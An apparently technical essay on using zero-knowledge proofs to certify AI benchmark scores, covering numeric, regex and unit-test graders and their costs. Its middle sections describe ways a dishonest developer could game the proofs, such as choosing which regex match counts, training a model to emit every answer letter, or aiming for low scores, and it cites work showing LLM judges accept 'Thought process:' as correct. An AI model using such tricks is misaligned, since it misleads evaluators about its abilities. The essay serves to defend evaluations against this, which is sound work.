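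The circuit then has to show that 3141 is at least 3130 and at most 3150. Finite fields have no natural order because their numbers wrap around, so this takes an extra step. RareSkills' *Indicate Then Constrain* describes the usual method. To compare x and y, both below 2ⁿ⁻¹, the circuit calculates 2ⁿ⁻¹ + (x − y), and the prover supplies the n bits of the result. The circuit checks that each bit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. The top bit is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

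A 64-bit comparison takes 65 constraints, and checking a tolerance takes two, so the check needs about as many constraints as matching the whole string. The number of bits has to stay well below the field's bit length. Otherwise a number can have two valid binary representations, and the prover can choose between them.

Numeric circuits can give different results from ordinary grading software in borderline cases. Most software uses floating-point arithmetic, in which 1.1 − 1.0 is slightly above 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.1, a Python grader that subtracts the two numbers rejects the answer 1.1 for the reference 1.0, but a circuit that uses whole numbers accepts it. The difference matters if the developer claims that the circuit reproduces an existing benchmark's grader, but not much if the evaluator publishes the circuit's rule as the grader.

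Fractions are easier to grade because the circuit can compare a/b with c/d by checking that a·d = c·b. For example, it accepts 6/8 for 3/4 because 6 × 4 = 3 × 8. This check takes two multiplications and one is-zero test. The circuit also has to treat a zero denominator as a wrong answer, because "0/0" would otherwise match every reference.

To compare answers with units, the circuit needs another table, which gives each unit's dimension and scale, such as length and 1,000 for kilometres. It looks up both units, requires their dimensions to match, and multiplies each number by its scale before comparing the results. A grader that just deleted the units would accept "1200 km" for "1200 m".

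### Where formulas defeat the circuit

Formulas are much harder to grade, because one answer can have many correct forms. For example, (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, and 1/√2 equals √2/2. If both formulas are polynomials, a circuit can compare them at one random value of x, which is enough to pass or fail the answer. But the circuit first has to parse the formula, including its brackets, precedence rules and typesetting commands, and handle every possible layout within its size limit.

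Testing two formulas at a random point in a finite field no longer works when they contain roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions, since sin x has no natural meaning there. The prover could supply a chain of algebraic steps from one formula to the other for the circuit to check, but this can only prove that an answer passes. A missing chain doesn't prove that the formulas differ, because the prover may not have looked hard for one, and a developer who wants a low score has a reason not to. For a rich enough set of functions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent.

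Ordinary graders check formulas with algebra software that applies many identities and sometimes fails to reach an answer. A hand-written circuit for that software would be very long and hard to check. I would write circuits by hand for formulas up to polynomials, and run the existing software inside a zkVM for anything more complex.

 

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that when a question asks for a simplified expression, a grader should reject an equivalent but unsimplified answer, such as 6/8 instead of 3/4. The item therefore has to specify the required form.

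### Checking a relation instead of a reference

Some problems need no reference answer because anyone can check a solution directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues build a benchmark from two such problems in *P⁴Bench*. They publish the problems, and model providers prove that their answers are correct without revealing them. This is meant to keep answers from leaking into training data, and to let the public avoid trusting an organiser who keeps the whole test secret.

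One of their tasks is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which asks for true or false values that make a logical formula true. The formula is typically a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and every clause must hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause holds if

(1 − a) · b · (1 − c) = 0,

which takes two constraints. Another constraint per variable ensures that its value is 0 or 1. A formula with 200 variables and 850 clauses of this length would therefore need about 1,900 constraints.

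The other task is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x such that gˣ = h modulo p, given g, h and a prime p. Finding x is hard when the numbers are large, but checking it takes only a squaring and at most one more multiplication for each bit of x.

Zhao and colleagues ran experiments with frontier language models and report that the benchmark distinguished the models' abilities and that making and checking the proofs was practical. Their circuits check the answer but not where it came from. The statement being proved contains no model weights, so the proof is equally valid if the provider found the solution with a standard SAT solver and credited it to its model. To rule this out, the provider would also have to prove the model's inference and link it to the answer through a shared commitment, which brings back most of the proving work that checking only the answer avoids.

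In principle, the approach extends well beyond these two tasks. By a classic theorem, given in lecture slides from MIT, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and one-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Many questions have no short solution to check. For example, if a SAT formula can't be satisfied, the right answer is "unsatisfiable", and proving it can take a very long chain of logical steps. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) tested an earlier system, ZKUNSAT, on 510 such proofs from a 2002 solver competition. ZKUNSAT certified 220 and ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory on the other 290, because it needs a separate commitment for every intermediate step.

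Good problems are also hard to write. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses an AI agent to build its tasks. The agent is told to write problems with a hidden structure, which someone who understands the structure can solve within ten minutes and anyone else finds difficult. It must also supply a working verifier and prove that the verifier is sound. Puzzles in mathematics and computer science can meet these conditions, but questions about contract law can't.

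### Scoring by likelihood

An evaluator can avoid free text by measuring the probability the model assigns to a fixed text. If the reference answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave both tokens a probability of 1 would score 0. The grader doesn't have to extract or normalise anything, and the developer has no random seed to manipulate.

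Liang and colleagues' protocol proves scores of this kind. A mask selects the tokens that count, so the evaluator can include the question in the text and score only the answer. The same circuit can also compare the losses on two groups of texts, as a fairness test, or measure the loss on refusals, as a safety test. The final scoring step happens in the model's output layer, which accounts for only 0.1% to 1.5% of the proving time. Softmax, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities inside the model, takes 56% to 64%.

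| Cost for a 512-token text | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights (once per model) | 138 to 206 seconds | About half an hour |
| Proving | 41 to 59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Verifying | Under half a second | Under half a second |

The half hour is an estimate from their figure of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. The proofs for the smaller models are about 17 to 20 megabytes. All the timings assume the prover has a data-centre GPU to itself. Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared the GPU.

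The proving times are sums of the times for separate operations, not timings of a complete proof. The proof covers only a quantised copy of the weights. The test texts are public inputs, so the test can't be confidential. The proof also doesn't cover training, so it doesn't show how the developer produced the weights or which data it used.

A proved loss also measures something different from a proved pass rate. If the reference is "6" and the model would have written "six", the loss is high even though the model's answer is correct. Someone also has to decide which losses are acceptable, and Liang and colleagues say that each new task needs its own calibration data.

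### How often strict matching rejects correct answers

Strict matching can also reject "six" when the expected answer is "6", and a proof makes this error harder to notice because readers can't see the rejected answers. Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million replies from over 50 models on 15 datasets, and found that graders commonly fail because they extract the wrong piece of text or don't recognise an equivalent form of the answer. Li, Li and colleagues, in *VerifyBench*, also find that rule-based graders struggle with long and varied replies. Language-model judges are more flexible, but they can accept wrong answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that two large open models often accepted the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

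These benchmarks aren't designed to give a standard rate of false rejections to subtract. Liu and colleagues removed the replies that smaller models graded unanimously, then those to which a stronger model gave the same grade under several prompts, and had people label the rest. Any grader will do worse on the remaining replies than on an ordinary test. The rate also depends on the candidate model, since some models follow formatting instructions better than others.

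That dependence can change a ranking. Suppose model A answers 70% of items correctly and model B answers 66%, but the matcher rejects 10% of A's correct answers and only 2% of B's. The proved scores are 63% for A and about 65% for B, so B ranks higher even though A is more accurate and both proofs are valid.

An evaluator can estimate how often the matcher rejects correct answers by marking a random sample of the rejected answers by hand. If the matcher rejects 370 of A's 1,000 answers, and 19 of a sample of 100 turn out to be correct, then it wrongly rejected about 70 of the 370, and A's real score is close to 70%. When the answers are secret, the developer can publish commitments to them and open only the sampled ones to an auditor, who should choose the sample.

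## Regular-expression graders in circuits

A regular-expression grader searches the reply for a pattern and keeps part of the match, called the capture. For example, the pattern `Answer: ([A-D])` matches the word "Answer", a colon, a space and one letter from A to D. The round brackets mark the capture, here the letter, which the grader then compares with the reference using the is-zero test.

Suppose the model replies "Answer: B. No, wait. Answer: C". The pattern matches in two places, so the grade depends on which match counts. Python's ordinary search function returns the first, which gives B. Code written for models that revise their answers will often list all the matches and take the last, which gives C. The proof has to enforce whichever rule the benchmark's code uses.

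### From a pattern to an automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads a text one character at a time, and may change state after each character. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2026) notes that Thompson's construction, a classic method, turns any ordinary pattern into an automaton in linear time. The result is a non-deterministic finite automaton (NFA), which can have several possible moves for the same character.

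For a search with the example pattern, the NFA has a start state 0 that loops on every character and a chain of states 1 to 9 that matches "Answer: " and then the letter. When the NFA reads an "A" in state 0, it can stay there, treating the "A" as ordinary text, or move to state 1, treating it as the start of a match. The text contains a match if at least one sequence of moves reaches state 9.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has exactly one move for each state and character. A compiler builds one by making each DFA state stand for a set of NFA states. After "Ans", the NFA could be in state 0 or state 3, so the DFA has a state for that pair. For this pattern, nine DFA states track how many characters of "Answer: " have been matched so far, from 0 to 8. Four more states, "found A" to "found D", record the first match, and the DFA never leaves them, so it has 13 states in total.

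The compiler writes the moves as a transition table with a row for every state and byte. In state 3, a "w" leads to state 4, an "A" leads to state 1 because a new match may be starting, and anything else leads to state 0. In state 8, a "B" leads to "found B".

### Proving a run

Let b₁ to bₙ be the bytes of the reply and s₀ to sₙ the automaton's states, one after each byte. The prover supplies the states as private values. The circuit checks that s₀ is 0 and that, for every i from 1 to n,

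(sᵢ₋₁, bᵢ, sᵢ) is a row of the transition table.

The lookup argument that normalises characters in an exact-match grader also works here. The table has only one row for each pair of state and byte, so a given text has only one valid sequence of states, and the prover cannot choose a different one. If the final state sₙ is "found B", the grader extracted a B.

Running the automaton on a 2,000-byte reply takes 2,000 lookups in a table of 3,328 rows (13 states × 256 byte values). A circuit without lookups has to express the table as equations. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way, a chain of if-statements ("if the state is 0 and the character is a, go to 1") that the circuit evaluates in full for every character. The number of checks grows with characters × states × alphabet size, which here is about 6.7 million. A compiler can group bytes that the automaton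 treats alike, but here that still leaves 12 groups and 312,000 checks.

Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*. They wrote the same automata in Circom, where the circuit compares each byte with every transition, and in Noir, a circuit language with lookups. Their simplest pattern took 41,096 constraints in Circom and 48,964 gates in Noir, while a pattern for email addresses took 779,101 constraints and 65,275 gates. Constraints and gates are different units, so proving times are a better comparison. On a laptop, the email-address pattern took 8.5 seconds to prove in Circom and 0.55 seconds in Noir. Some of that gap comes from the proof systems behind the two languages, since Noir was also about five times faster on the simplest pattern.

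### How a prover can choose the letter

Londhe and colleagues' prover finds the match with ordinary software, then gives the circuit the matched bytes and a path of NFA states. The circuit checks that the path begins in a start state, follows the transitions and ends in an accepting state. This suits emails, where the message may be long and the relevant part short, because the regular-expression part of the proof doesn't have to process the rest.

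The path relation is unsafe for grading because it has no condition on other matches in the text. In the example reply, a path over bytes 1 to 9 gives a valid proof that the pattern extracts B, and a path over bytes 22 to 30 gives a valid proof that it extracts C. A developer who knows the reference answer can choose the letter that matches it, or one that doesn't to get a low score. The developer could even train a model to end every reply with "Answer: A Answer: B Answer: C Answer: D" and prove a perfect score on any four-option test.

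Londhe and colleagues prove that nobody can extract two different captures from one email with one pattern, but their definitions treat extraction as a function with a single result. The path check alone guarantees a single result only when the text has one possible match. The instructions for an earlier version of their software, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, also warn that the starting position of the match is likely to be an unconstrained number that the prover supplies, and they advise developers to add checks on the bytes before and after the match.

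### Forcing the first or the last match

The 13-state DFA forces the first match because it reads the whole reply and never leaves a state such as "found B" once it enters it. To find the last match, the automaton has to keep searching after each match. It could use 45 states, one for each combination of progress (0 to 8) and latest letter (none, A, B, C or D), but keeping 9 states and storing the letter in a separate value L is simpler.

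Each row of the table gets a flag m, which is 1 if the row completes a match and 0 otherwise. L starts at 0, and for each byte the circuit sets

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ · (bᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁).

If m is 0, L stays the same. If m is 1, the new letter replaces the old one. On the example reply, which is 30 characters long, the two automata behave like this:

| Characters | Text | First-match state | Last-match state | L |
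|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | "Answer: " | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 0 |
| 9 | "B" | found B | 0 | 66 (B) |
| 10 to 21 | ". No, wait. " | found B | 0 | 66 (B) |
| 22 to 29 | "Answer: " | found B | 1 to 8 | 66 (B) |
| 30 | "C" | found B | 0 | 67 (C) |

If L is still 0 at the end, the reply is unparsable.

Even "the last match" can mean two things. If a model repeats the label and writes "Answer: Answer: B", Python's function for listing all matches first finds "Answer: A", using the "A" of the second "Answer". It then continues from "nswer: B" and finds nothing more, so the last match is A. Some code instead puts a greedy `.*` before the pattern, which finds the match that starts latest, here B. In the circuit, the rules differ in a single row of the table. After reading "A" in state 8, the automaton goes to state 0 under the listing rule and to state 1 under the greedy rule.

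When a pattern's matches can differ in length, the match that starts first may not end first. In the text "abcd", the pattern `abcd|bc` can match the whole string or just "bc". Python returns "abcd" because it starts earlier, but an automaton that stops at the first completed match returns "bc". To get Python's answer, the circuit can first run an automaton for the reversed pattern from right to left, marking every position where a match could start, and then run forwards from the leftmost mark. This adds about one lookup per character.

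A circuit doesn't always need to read the whole reply. To prove that a match is the last, it only has to show that no match starts later, so in the example it could read just the final nine characters. But to hide the answer's position, a developer would have to prove every reply as if it were the worst case. And if the commitment shared by the two proofs is an ordinary sequential hash, the grader's proof has to hash the whole reply anyway.

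### Proving that nothing matched

Suppose the model writes "I think it's B." The grader finds no match and marks the reply as unparsable. With a DFA, the prover proves this the same way as a match. The run ends in one of the non-accepting states, 0 to 8, and because a DFA has only one run on a given text, this shows that the text contains no match.

A single non-accepting path through an NFA can't show that a text doesn't match, because another path may accept it. In the example, the NFA's start state loops on every character, so one path stays in state 0 from the first character to the last, whatever the text is. That path exists for "I think it's B." and also for "Answer: B", which does match.

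To prove a non-match with an NFA, the circuit would have to track every state the NFA could be in after each character, which takes constraints proportional to the number of characters times the number of states. Converting to a DFA usually takes fewer constraints, provided the DFA isn't too big. Some patterns make it huge. A DFA that searches for `a.{100}b`, an "a" with a "b" exactly 101 places after it, has to track which of the recent characters were "a", and Angel and colleagues say this takes 2¹⁰⁰ states. *Hardness and Approximation for Compressing Deterministic Finite Automata* (2026) reports that the combined DFAs for the pattern collections in network intrusion detection systems are too large to use. A grader normally has one short pattern, so this problem will rarely arise.

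### The published systems

Reef (Angel et al.) lets a prover show that a committed text matches, or doesn't match, a public pattern without revealing the text. Its automaton can skip characters that don't affect the match. For the pattern `a.*b`, the prover reads the "a", jumps ahead to a "b", and proves two steps, however long the text is. Lookups check the characters and compare each jump with a table of permitted lengths. The proof consists of many identical steps, each of which also checks the proof of the steps before it, so memory use stays low.

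On a 16-core server, Reef took 3.5 seconds for a 415-character email and a pattern of 331 states, while the DFA approaches in the comparison took more than an hour. For a 128-character network query, Reef took 1.9 seconds and the plain DFA circuit took 18.6 seconds. Reef also completed a proof about a DNA sequence of 32 million characters in 26 seconds, but the prover could skip most of the sequence because the relevant positions were public. Without that shortcut, the proof took almost five hours. Compiling a pattern took from 18 seconds to almost four minutes, but each pattern is compiled only once.

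ZK Email, the project that Londhe and most of Londhe's co-authors work on, has released two generations of a tool called zk-regex. The first wrote a DFA into the circuit as equations, and the second checks a path through an NFA. The table gives Londhe and colleagues' measurements of both, for 15 patterns and 64 bytes of input on an Apple laptop.

| System | How the proof works | Text length | Proving time |
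|---|---|---|---|
| Reef, by Angel and colleagues | Skipping automaton, with lookups | 9 characters to 32 million | 1.9 to 26 seconds |
| zk-regex, first version | DFA as equations | 64 bytes | 0.9 to 2.6 seconds |
| zk-regex, second version in Circom | NFA path as equations | 64 bytes | 1.4 to 8.5 seconds |
| zk-regex, second version in Noir | NFA path, with lookups | 64 bytes | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds |

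Nobody has run Reef and the second zk-regex on the same patterns and machine, so the rows can't be used to rank them. All four hide the text and assume a public pattern, but the zk-regex tools reveal the part the pattern captures, because email users want to show part of a message, such as the sender's domain. A grader would have to keep the captured text private and pass it to the comparison.

The second Noir version had the same number of gates for inputs of 64 and 512 bytes because its circuit reads only the match. It therefore leaves out work a grader needs, which reduces its apparent advantage on long replies. Londhe and colleagues put one lookup at about 14.5 gates, so running over the whole text of a 2,000-byte reply, with one lookup per byte, would take about 29,000 gates. That is less than the total for their simplest pattern, so it would probably take well under a second or two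 on a laptop. Reef also loses some of its advantage, because a prover can't skip text that it has to show contains no match. Angel and colleagues say Reef has to check every character for a pattern such as `^[a-b]*$`.

They suggest that Zombie does better on short texts or when the pattern covers most of the text, though they didn't test this. Zombie uses an NFA, and the number of constraints it needs is proportional to the number of characters times the number of states. In zkreg, by Raymond and colleagues, the prover has a secret string and the automaton is public. zkreg needs only about as many constraints as the number of characters plus the number of states, but it handles only fixed strings. Fixed strings would be enough for a four-option test, whose author could list "Answer: A" to "Answer: D" as four strings.

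The Circom versions use Groth16, a proof system that needs a new trusted setup for each circuit, which is a burden if an evaluator has many patterns. Anyone who keeps the secret randomness from a setup can forge proofs, so the developer must not run it alone. Noir's proof system needs no setup for each circuit, but its proofs are about 14 kilobytes, compared with less than one for Groth16.

Evaluators can also run the automaton in a zkVM. *Prezta* (2026), a system for proving access-control decisions, compiles each pattern to a DFA in advance and loads the table into the guest program, which then only looks up transitions. *Prezta* treats the compilation as trusted. In an evaluation, readers could check this step by compiling the published pattern themselves and comparing the tables.

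### What practical regex libraries add

Python and Perl patterns have features that finite automata either can't implement or implement differently. The Rust library behind the second zk-regex leaves out several of these features so that matching always takes linear time. A grader's author who wants a proof that takes little compute has to rewrite patterns that use them.

A backreference matches only a repeat of text captured earlier, as in `(.*) = \1`, which matches the same text on both sides of an equals sign. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't remember a string of arbitrary length. Neither Reef nor zk-regex supports backreferences. A grader that needs one can instead capture both parts and compare them with the fingerprint method for exact matches.

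Lookahead checks what follows a match without including it. The example pattern wrongly extracts B from "Answer: Because the sample is small", and the usual fix is `Answer: ([A-D])(?![A-Za-z])`, where the last part means "not followed by a letter". Reef accepts lookahead, but zk-regex doesn't compile it. `Answer: ([A-D])[^A-Za-z]` works here without lookahead, as long as the circuit puts a padding byte after the reply, because the pattern has to read one character past the answer letter. In general, an ordinary automaton can simulate lookahead, but the number of states may grow exponentially.

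Greedy versus lazy matching is the most dangerous difference, because the rewritten pattern can compile and then give different answers. On the text "<a>b>", the greedy pattern `<.*>` matches everything and the lazy pattern `<.*?>` matches "<a>". Londhe and colleagues found that the first zk-regex compiled lazy patterns but may silently treat them as greedy, and they say the second version keeps the exact behaviour. An honest prover will get the right match, because the Rust library finds it. But both matches have valid paths, and the relation Londhe and colleagues define accepts any valid path, so a dishonest prover could apparently choose either. A grader's author can avoid this by naming the characters to exclude, as in `<[^>]*>`, which has only one possible match from any starting point.

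The main difficulty with Unicode classes is table size. In a Python text pattern, `\d` matches a digit in any script, including the Arabic-Indic ٣. Circuits work on bytes, so the compiler has to turn each class into byte sequences, as the second zk-regex does. The author of a maths grader could write `[0-9]` and not match digits in other scripts, or keep `\d` and state which Unicode version the table follows, since new versions add characters.

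Ordinary regular expressions cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Many maths benchmarks ask for the answer in a LaTeX box, such as `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and a lazy pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts `\frac{1`. An automaton can count braces up to a fixed depth, so a grader can allow, say, five levels and treat deeper answers as unparsable. In *Coral*, Angel, Celi and colleagues prove that a hidden text follows a context-free grammar, a kind of rule that allows unlimited nesting. That would also suit graders that read answers in JSON, a nested data format.

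### Checking that a rewritten pattern is equivalent

An author who rewrites a pattern should show that the new one gives the same grades as the old one. Kolesar, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, present Crêpe, a tool for proving that two hidden patterns accept the same strings. Their main example compares `(a*a)*`, which can make a matching program take exponential time, with the harmless `a*`. They mention that a pattern of the slow type caused a 27-minute outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2019.

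The proof uses derivatives. The derivative of a pattern for a character is the pattern for whatever may come next, so after "a", `ab|ac` becomes `b|c`. In the example, `a*` and `(a*a)*` both accept the empty string, and neither allows any character except "a". After an "a", `a*` stays the same, while `(a*a)*` becomes a slightly longer pattern that then repeats. Once both patterns have entered a cycle without disagreeing, they can never disagree. Kolesar and colleagues tested Crêpe on hundreds of proofs for patterns of 2 to 60 characters, and it validated 84% of them in 15 seconds or less.

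Two patterns that accept the same strings can still extract different answers. On the reply "Answer: 12", Python extracts 1 with `Answer: (1|12)` and 12 with `Answer: (12|1)`, because it tries the alternatives in order. Crêpe's patterns have no captures and no rule for choosing between matches, so the author would have to compare whole replies instead. For the four-letter grader, this means proving four equivalences, one for each letter, to show that both graders assign that letter to the same set of replies. If all four hold, the graders also agree on which replies are unparsable. Each set has its own pattern, but Crêpe's patterns have no negation, which makes a condition like "the first match is B" awkward to write, so these patterns would probably be much longer than the ones in the tests.

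Crêpe's proofs are also interactive, so a reader has to take part in the exchange or trust someone who did. If the evaluator publishes both patterns, no proof is needed, because anyone can turn the two graders into DFAs and compare them with a standard algorithm, which takes a moment for 13 states. Crêpe is useful when the evaluator wants to keep the pattern secret, for example to reuse the grader on a later model.

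## Unit-test graders in zero-knowledge virtual machines

An evaluator can build the circuit for a string comparison or pattern match before the candidate model answers. Unit tests run code that the model writes in its answer, so they need a zkVM. The developer runs the grader as the guest program, with the code and tests as private inputs, and proves the execution. zkAgent handles an agent's tool calls in a similar way.

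### One coding item, step by step

Suppose an item asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. The model writes:

`def second(xs): return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`

The code removes duplicates, sorts the rest and takes the second-to-last number. It fails when only one number is left, and two of the evaluator's four hidden tests cover that case.

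| Test | Input | Expected | What the code does | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 1, 2] | 2 | Returns 2 | Pass |
| 2 | [5, 5, 4] | 4 | Returns 4 | Pass |
| 3 | [7] | None | Raises an error | Fail |
| 4 | [2, 2] | None | Raises an error | Fail |

As Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, describe, a zkVM application also has a host, an ordinary program that prepares the guest's inputs. The host runs on the developer's machine. Here it passes in the model's reply, the random number from the reply's commitment, the item with its tests, and the neighbouring hashes that place the item in the evaluator's Merkle tree. The guest then does the following:

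1. It hashes the reply together with the random number and gets the commitment c, which is also a public output of the model proof.
2. It hashes the item and its tests and checks them against the Merkle root h_D.
3. It finds the code in the reply by a fixed rule, such as taking the last fenced code block.
4. It runs the code on each test input, compares the result with the expected value, and adds 1 to a counter for each pass.
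5. It writes the item's number, c, h_D and the pass count to its public output.

Step 4 accounts for almost all the work, which zkVM developers measure in cycles. Most instructions take one cycle. Hashing adds little. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* describes a dedicated SHA-256 circuit that takes about 68 cycles per 64-byte block. At that rate, hashing a 2,000-byte reply takes about 2,200 cycles, and the eight Merkle levels for a 164-item test take about 1,100 more.

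RISC Zero calls the result a receipt, which consists of a public journal and a cryptographic seal. For this item, the journal would record that two of four tests passed. Many coding benchmarks give credit only if every test passes, so the item scores 0. To keep the test results and score private, the developer gives the receipt to the outer proof as a private input.

### The trace and the program identifier

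The prover works from the execution trace, the record of everything the guest did. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes two of its tables. A read-only program table holds the compiled machine code. A CPU table has a row for each cycle, with the program counter (the address of the current instruction), the instruction and the values it used. Simplified to three instructions, the rows that count test 2 as a pass might look like this:

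| Program counter | Instruction | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 | Subtract the expected value from the returned value | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 4100 | Jump to 4108 if the difference isn't 0 | 0 | No jump |
| 4104 | Add 1 to the pass count | 1 and 1 | 2 |

To turn a fail into a pass, a developer has to falsify at least one row, and each way of doing so breaks a check. If the returned value is 3 and the developer writes a difference of 0, the row violates the constraint for subtraction. If the developer replaces the jump with a harmless instruction, the lookup into the program table fails, because that address holds a jump. If the developer changes the returned value, the memory check fails, because every read must give the value that the program last wrote to that address.

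These checks tie the run to the program table, and the program identifier ties the program table to the grader. RISC Zero's image ID contains a Merkle root of the initial memory, including the instructions. In SP1, another widely used zkVM, the verifying key serves as the identifier. The evaluator publishes the official grader's identifier, and the verifier rejects any proof with a different one. Readers can recompute the identifier from the source with the same compiler version. The identifier covers the compiled binary and not the source, as Tan and colleagues stress, so a compiler bug could make the binary behave differently from the source.

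### Interpreter or compiled guest

The candidate's code can enter the zkVM as data or as part of the program. If it enters as data, the guest program is an interpreter for the code's language. EQTY Lab's *PyZero*, a prototype from 2024, runs a version of RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, inside RISC Zero's zkVM. The same guest image can run many scripts, and the user can hide selected lines or arguments from the public record. A grader would hide the whole script. Because the image's identifier is the same for every answer, the evaluator can publish it before the test and the developer can build it into the outer proof.

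The interpreter's weakness is speed. For each operation in the candidate's code, it has to work out which operation it is, fetch the values and store the result, all of which takes instructions. *vApps* (2025), a paper on verifiable blockchain applications, gives cycle counts for calculating Fibonacci numbers in SP1:

| How the program ran | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
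| Compiled Rust | 16,947 | 124,947 | 1,204,947 |
| Wasmi, an interpreter for WebAssembly | 347,000 | 3,913,090 | 38,785,317 |
| Revm, an interpreter for Ethereum programs | 2,449,400 | 23,940,971 | 237,603,026 |

The compiled program takes exactly 12 cycles per step and 4,947 cycles for everything else. Wasmi takes 20 to 32 times as many cycles in total, and Revm takes 145 to 197 times as many. The paper has no figure for Python, but a Python interpreter's overhead is probably higher than Wasmi's because it has to check the type of every value while the program runs, and a WebAssembly interpreter doesn't.

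RustPython also differs from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, and can't load many libraries written in C, such as NumPy. A proof therefore establishes the score only for RustPython running in the guest. An answer that relies on a missing library fails, even if it would pass in the benchmark's usual software.

The second design compiles each answer, together with the test harness (the code that runs the tests), into a separate guest. The tests run at the speed of compiled code, but every answer produces a different binary and so a different identifier. If the answer is secret, readers can't rebuild the binary, so they can't use its identifier to check what the guest does. A developer could submit a guest that contains no answer and just writes "4 of 4" to the journal, and the proof would be valid for that guest.

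To close this gap, the developer could prove the compilation too. The compiler would run as a guest, take the committed reply and the tests as inputs, and output the identifier of the binary it produced. The outer proof would then check that the second guest has that identifier. But a production compiler typically takes a few tenths of a second, or roughly a billion instructions, to compile even a small program. If interpreting the code takes 30 times as many instructions as running the binary, compiling saves work only when the compiled tests run for more than about 35 million instructions. That takes over ten milliseconds on an ordinary computer, and most tests of short functions finish sooner.

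An auditor could do the compiling instead, but would see the answers. If the developer publishes the answers, the changing identifiers are harmless, but readers can run the tests themselves. The compiled design therefore suits long-running tests, or answers that the developer is willing to show to an auditor.

In the compiled design, readers also have to trust the compiler, because it processes new code from the candidate model on every item. Tan and colleagues show that someone who chooses the source code can trigger known compiler bugs on purpose. An interpreter is compiled only once, from source that anyone can inspect.

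### What the guest has to do without

Test authors usually assume a full computer, but a zkVM is close to a bare processor. *ZeroOS* links the guest program with a small library that answers some of the requests a program would normally make to Linux. Developers can then build programs in any compiled language with ordinary tools and include only the parts of the library they need, which keeps the trace short. The first release supports only a single process and no simultaneous threads.

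| Feature | What a zkVM offers | What this does to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Files and network | Nothing, unless the guest imitates them | Test data has to arrive as a private input, and code that downloads something fails |
| Other programs | One process | Code that launches a shell command fails |
| Threads | One thread | Threaded code fails or runs in a fixed order, so timing bugs may never appear |
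| Clock | No trusted time | The grader has to supply a fixed time or treat the call as an error |
| Random numbers | Only what the guest receives or calculates | The seed has to come from the committed grader |
| Floating point | Often only emulation in software | Numerical code takes many more cycles |

Grading can be random in ways an author doesn't expect. Python normally picks a random number at start-up that affects the order of strings in a set, so an answer that prints a set of strings can pass on one run and fail on the next. The grader has to fix this number, because otherwise a developer could choose one that gives the result they want.

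RISC Zero's zkVM has no floating-point instructions, so it must emulate floating-point operations in software. A basic one such as addition takes 60 to 140 cycles, compared with one or two for integers. SP1 doesn't support RISC-V's floating-point instructions either. Basic arithmetic should give the same results in careful emulation, but functions such as sine and exponential can differ in the last digit between math libraries. Tests that compare floating-point results should therefore allow a small tolerance.

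Compiled answers can also behave differently depending on where they run. SP1 version 4 uses 32-bit instructions and version 6.8.1 uses 64-bit ones, so a C program that stores a large number in a `long` variable may overflow on version 4 but not on version 6.8.1. Division by zero crashes a typical C program on a laptop, but Wen and colleagues note that the RISC-V standard defines the result as −1. The same faulty answer could therefore crash in the ordinary grader but keep running in the proved one, and perhaps even pass.

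### Failures need a recorded result

An ordinary grader counts a crash as a fail, but a crash in a zkVM can leave the developer with no result to prove. Tan and colleagues explain that when a check inside the guest fails, the guest panics (stops abruptly) without committing an output. When the guest attempts something the machine forbids, the zkVM stops with a fault. In both cases, the developer can't prove the expected output. If the guest panics on test 3 of the example, the developer has no valid proof that the item scored 0.

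The guest therefore has to contain the failure. In the interpreter design this is simple, because a Python error is a value that the interpreter returns to the surrounding Rust code. On test 3, the Rust code receives "IndexError", records a fail and starts test 4. Some answers can crash the interpreter, for example by calling a function endlessly until the stack overflows, or by growing a list until memory runs out. The grader needs limits on recursion depth and memory that are lower than the machine's, and an outcome to record when an answer reaches one.

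A compiled answer is harder to contain because if it crashes, the guest program crashes too. RISC Zero's halt operation includes an exit code, so a program that exits normally can report a failure, but a program that reads a forbidden address doesn't exit normally.

The evaluator also needs a rule for items that still yield no proof, perhaps because of a bug in the interpreter. The safest rule is to count them against the developer's claim, as fails if the developer claims that the model is capable and as passes if the developer claims that it can't do something dangerous.

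### Time limits in instructions

Some answers never finish running, so the grader needs the instruction limit described earlier. The grader must enforce that limit itself rather than leave it to the software that runs it. ZisK, another zkVM, stops a program with an error if it exceeds a maximum number of steps, which the user can raise with a command-line flag, according to ZisK's *Writing Programs*. A grader can't use this limit because the developer chooses it and the stopped run has no result to prove.

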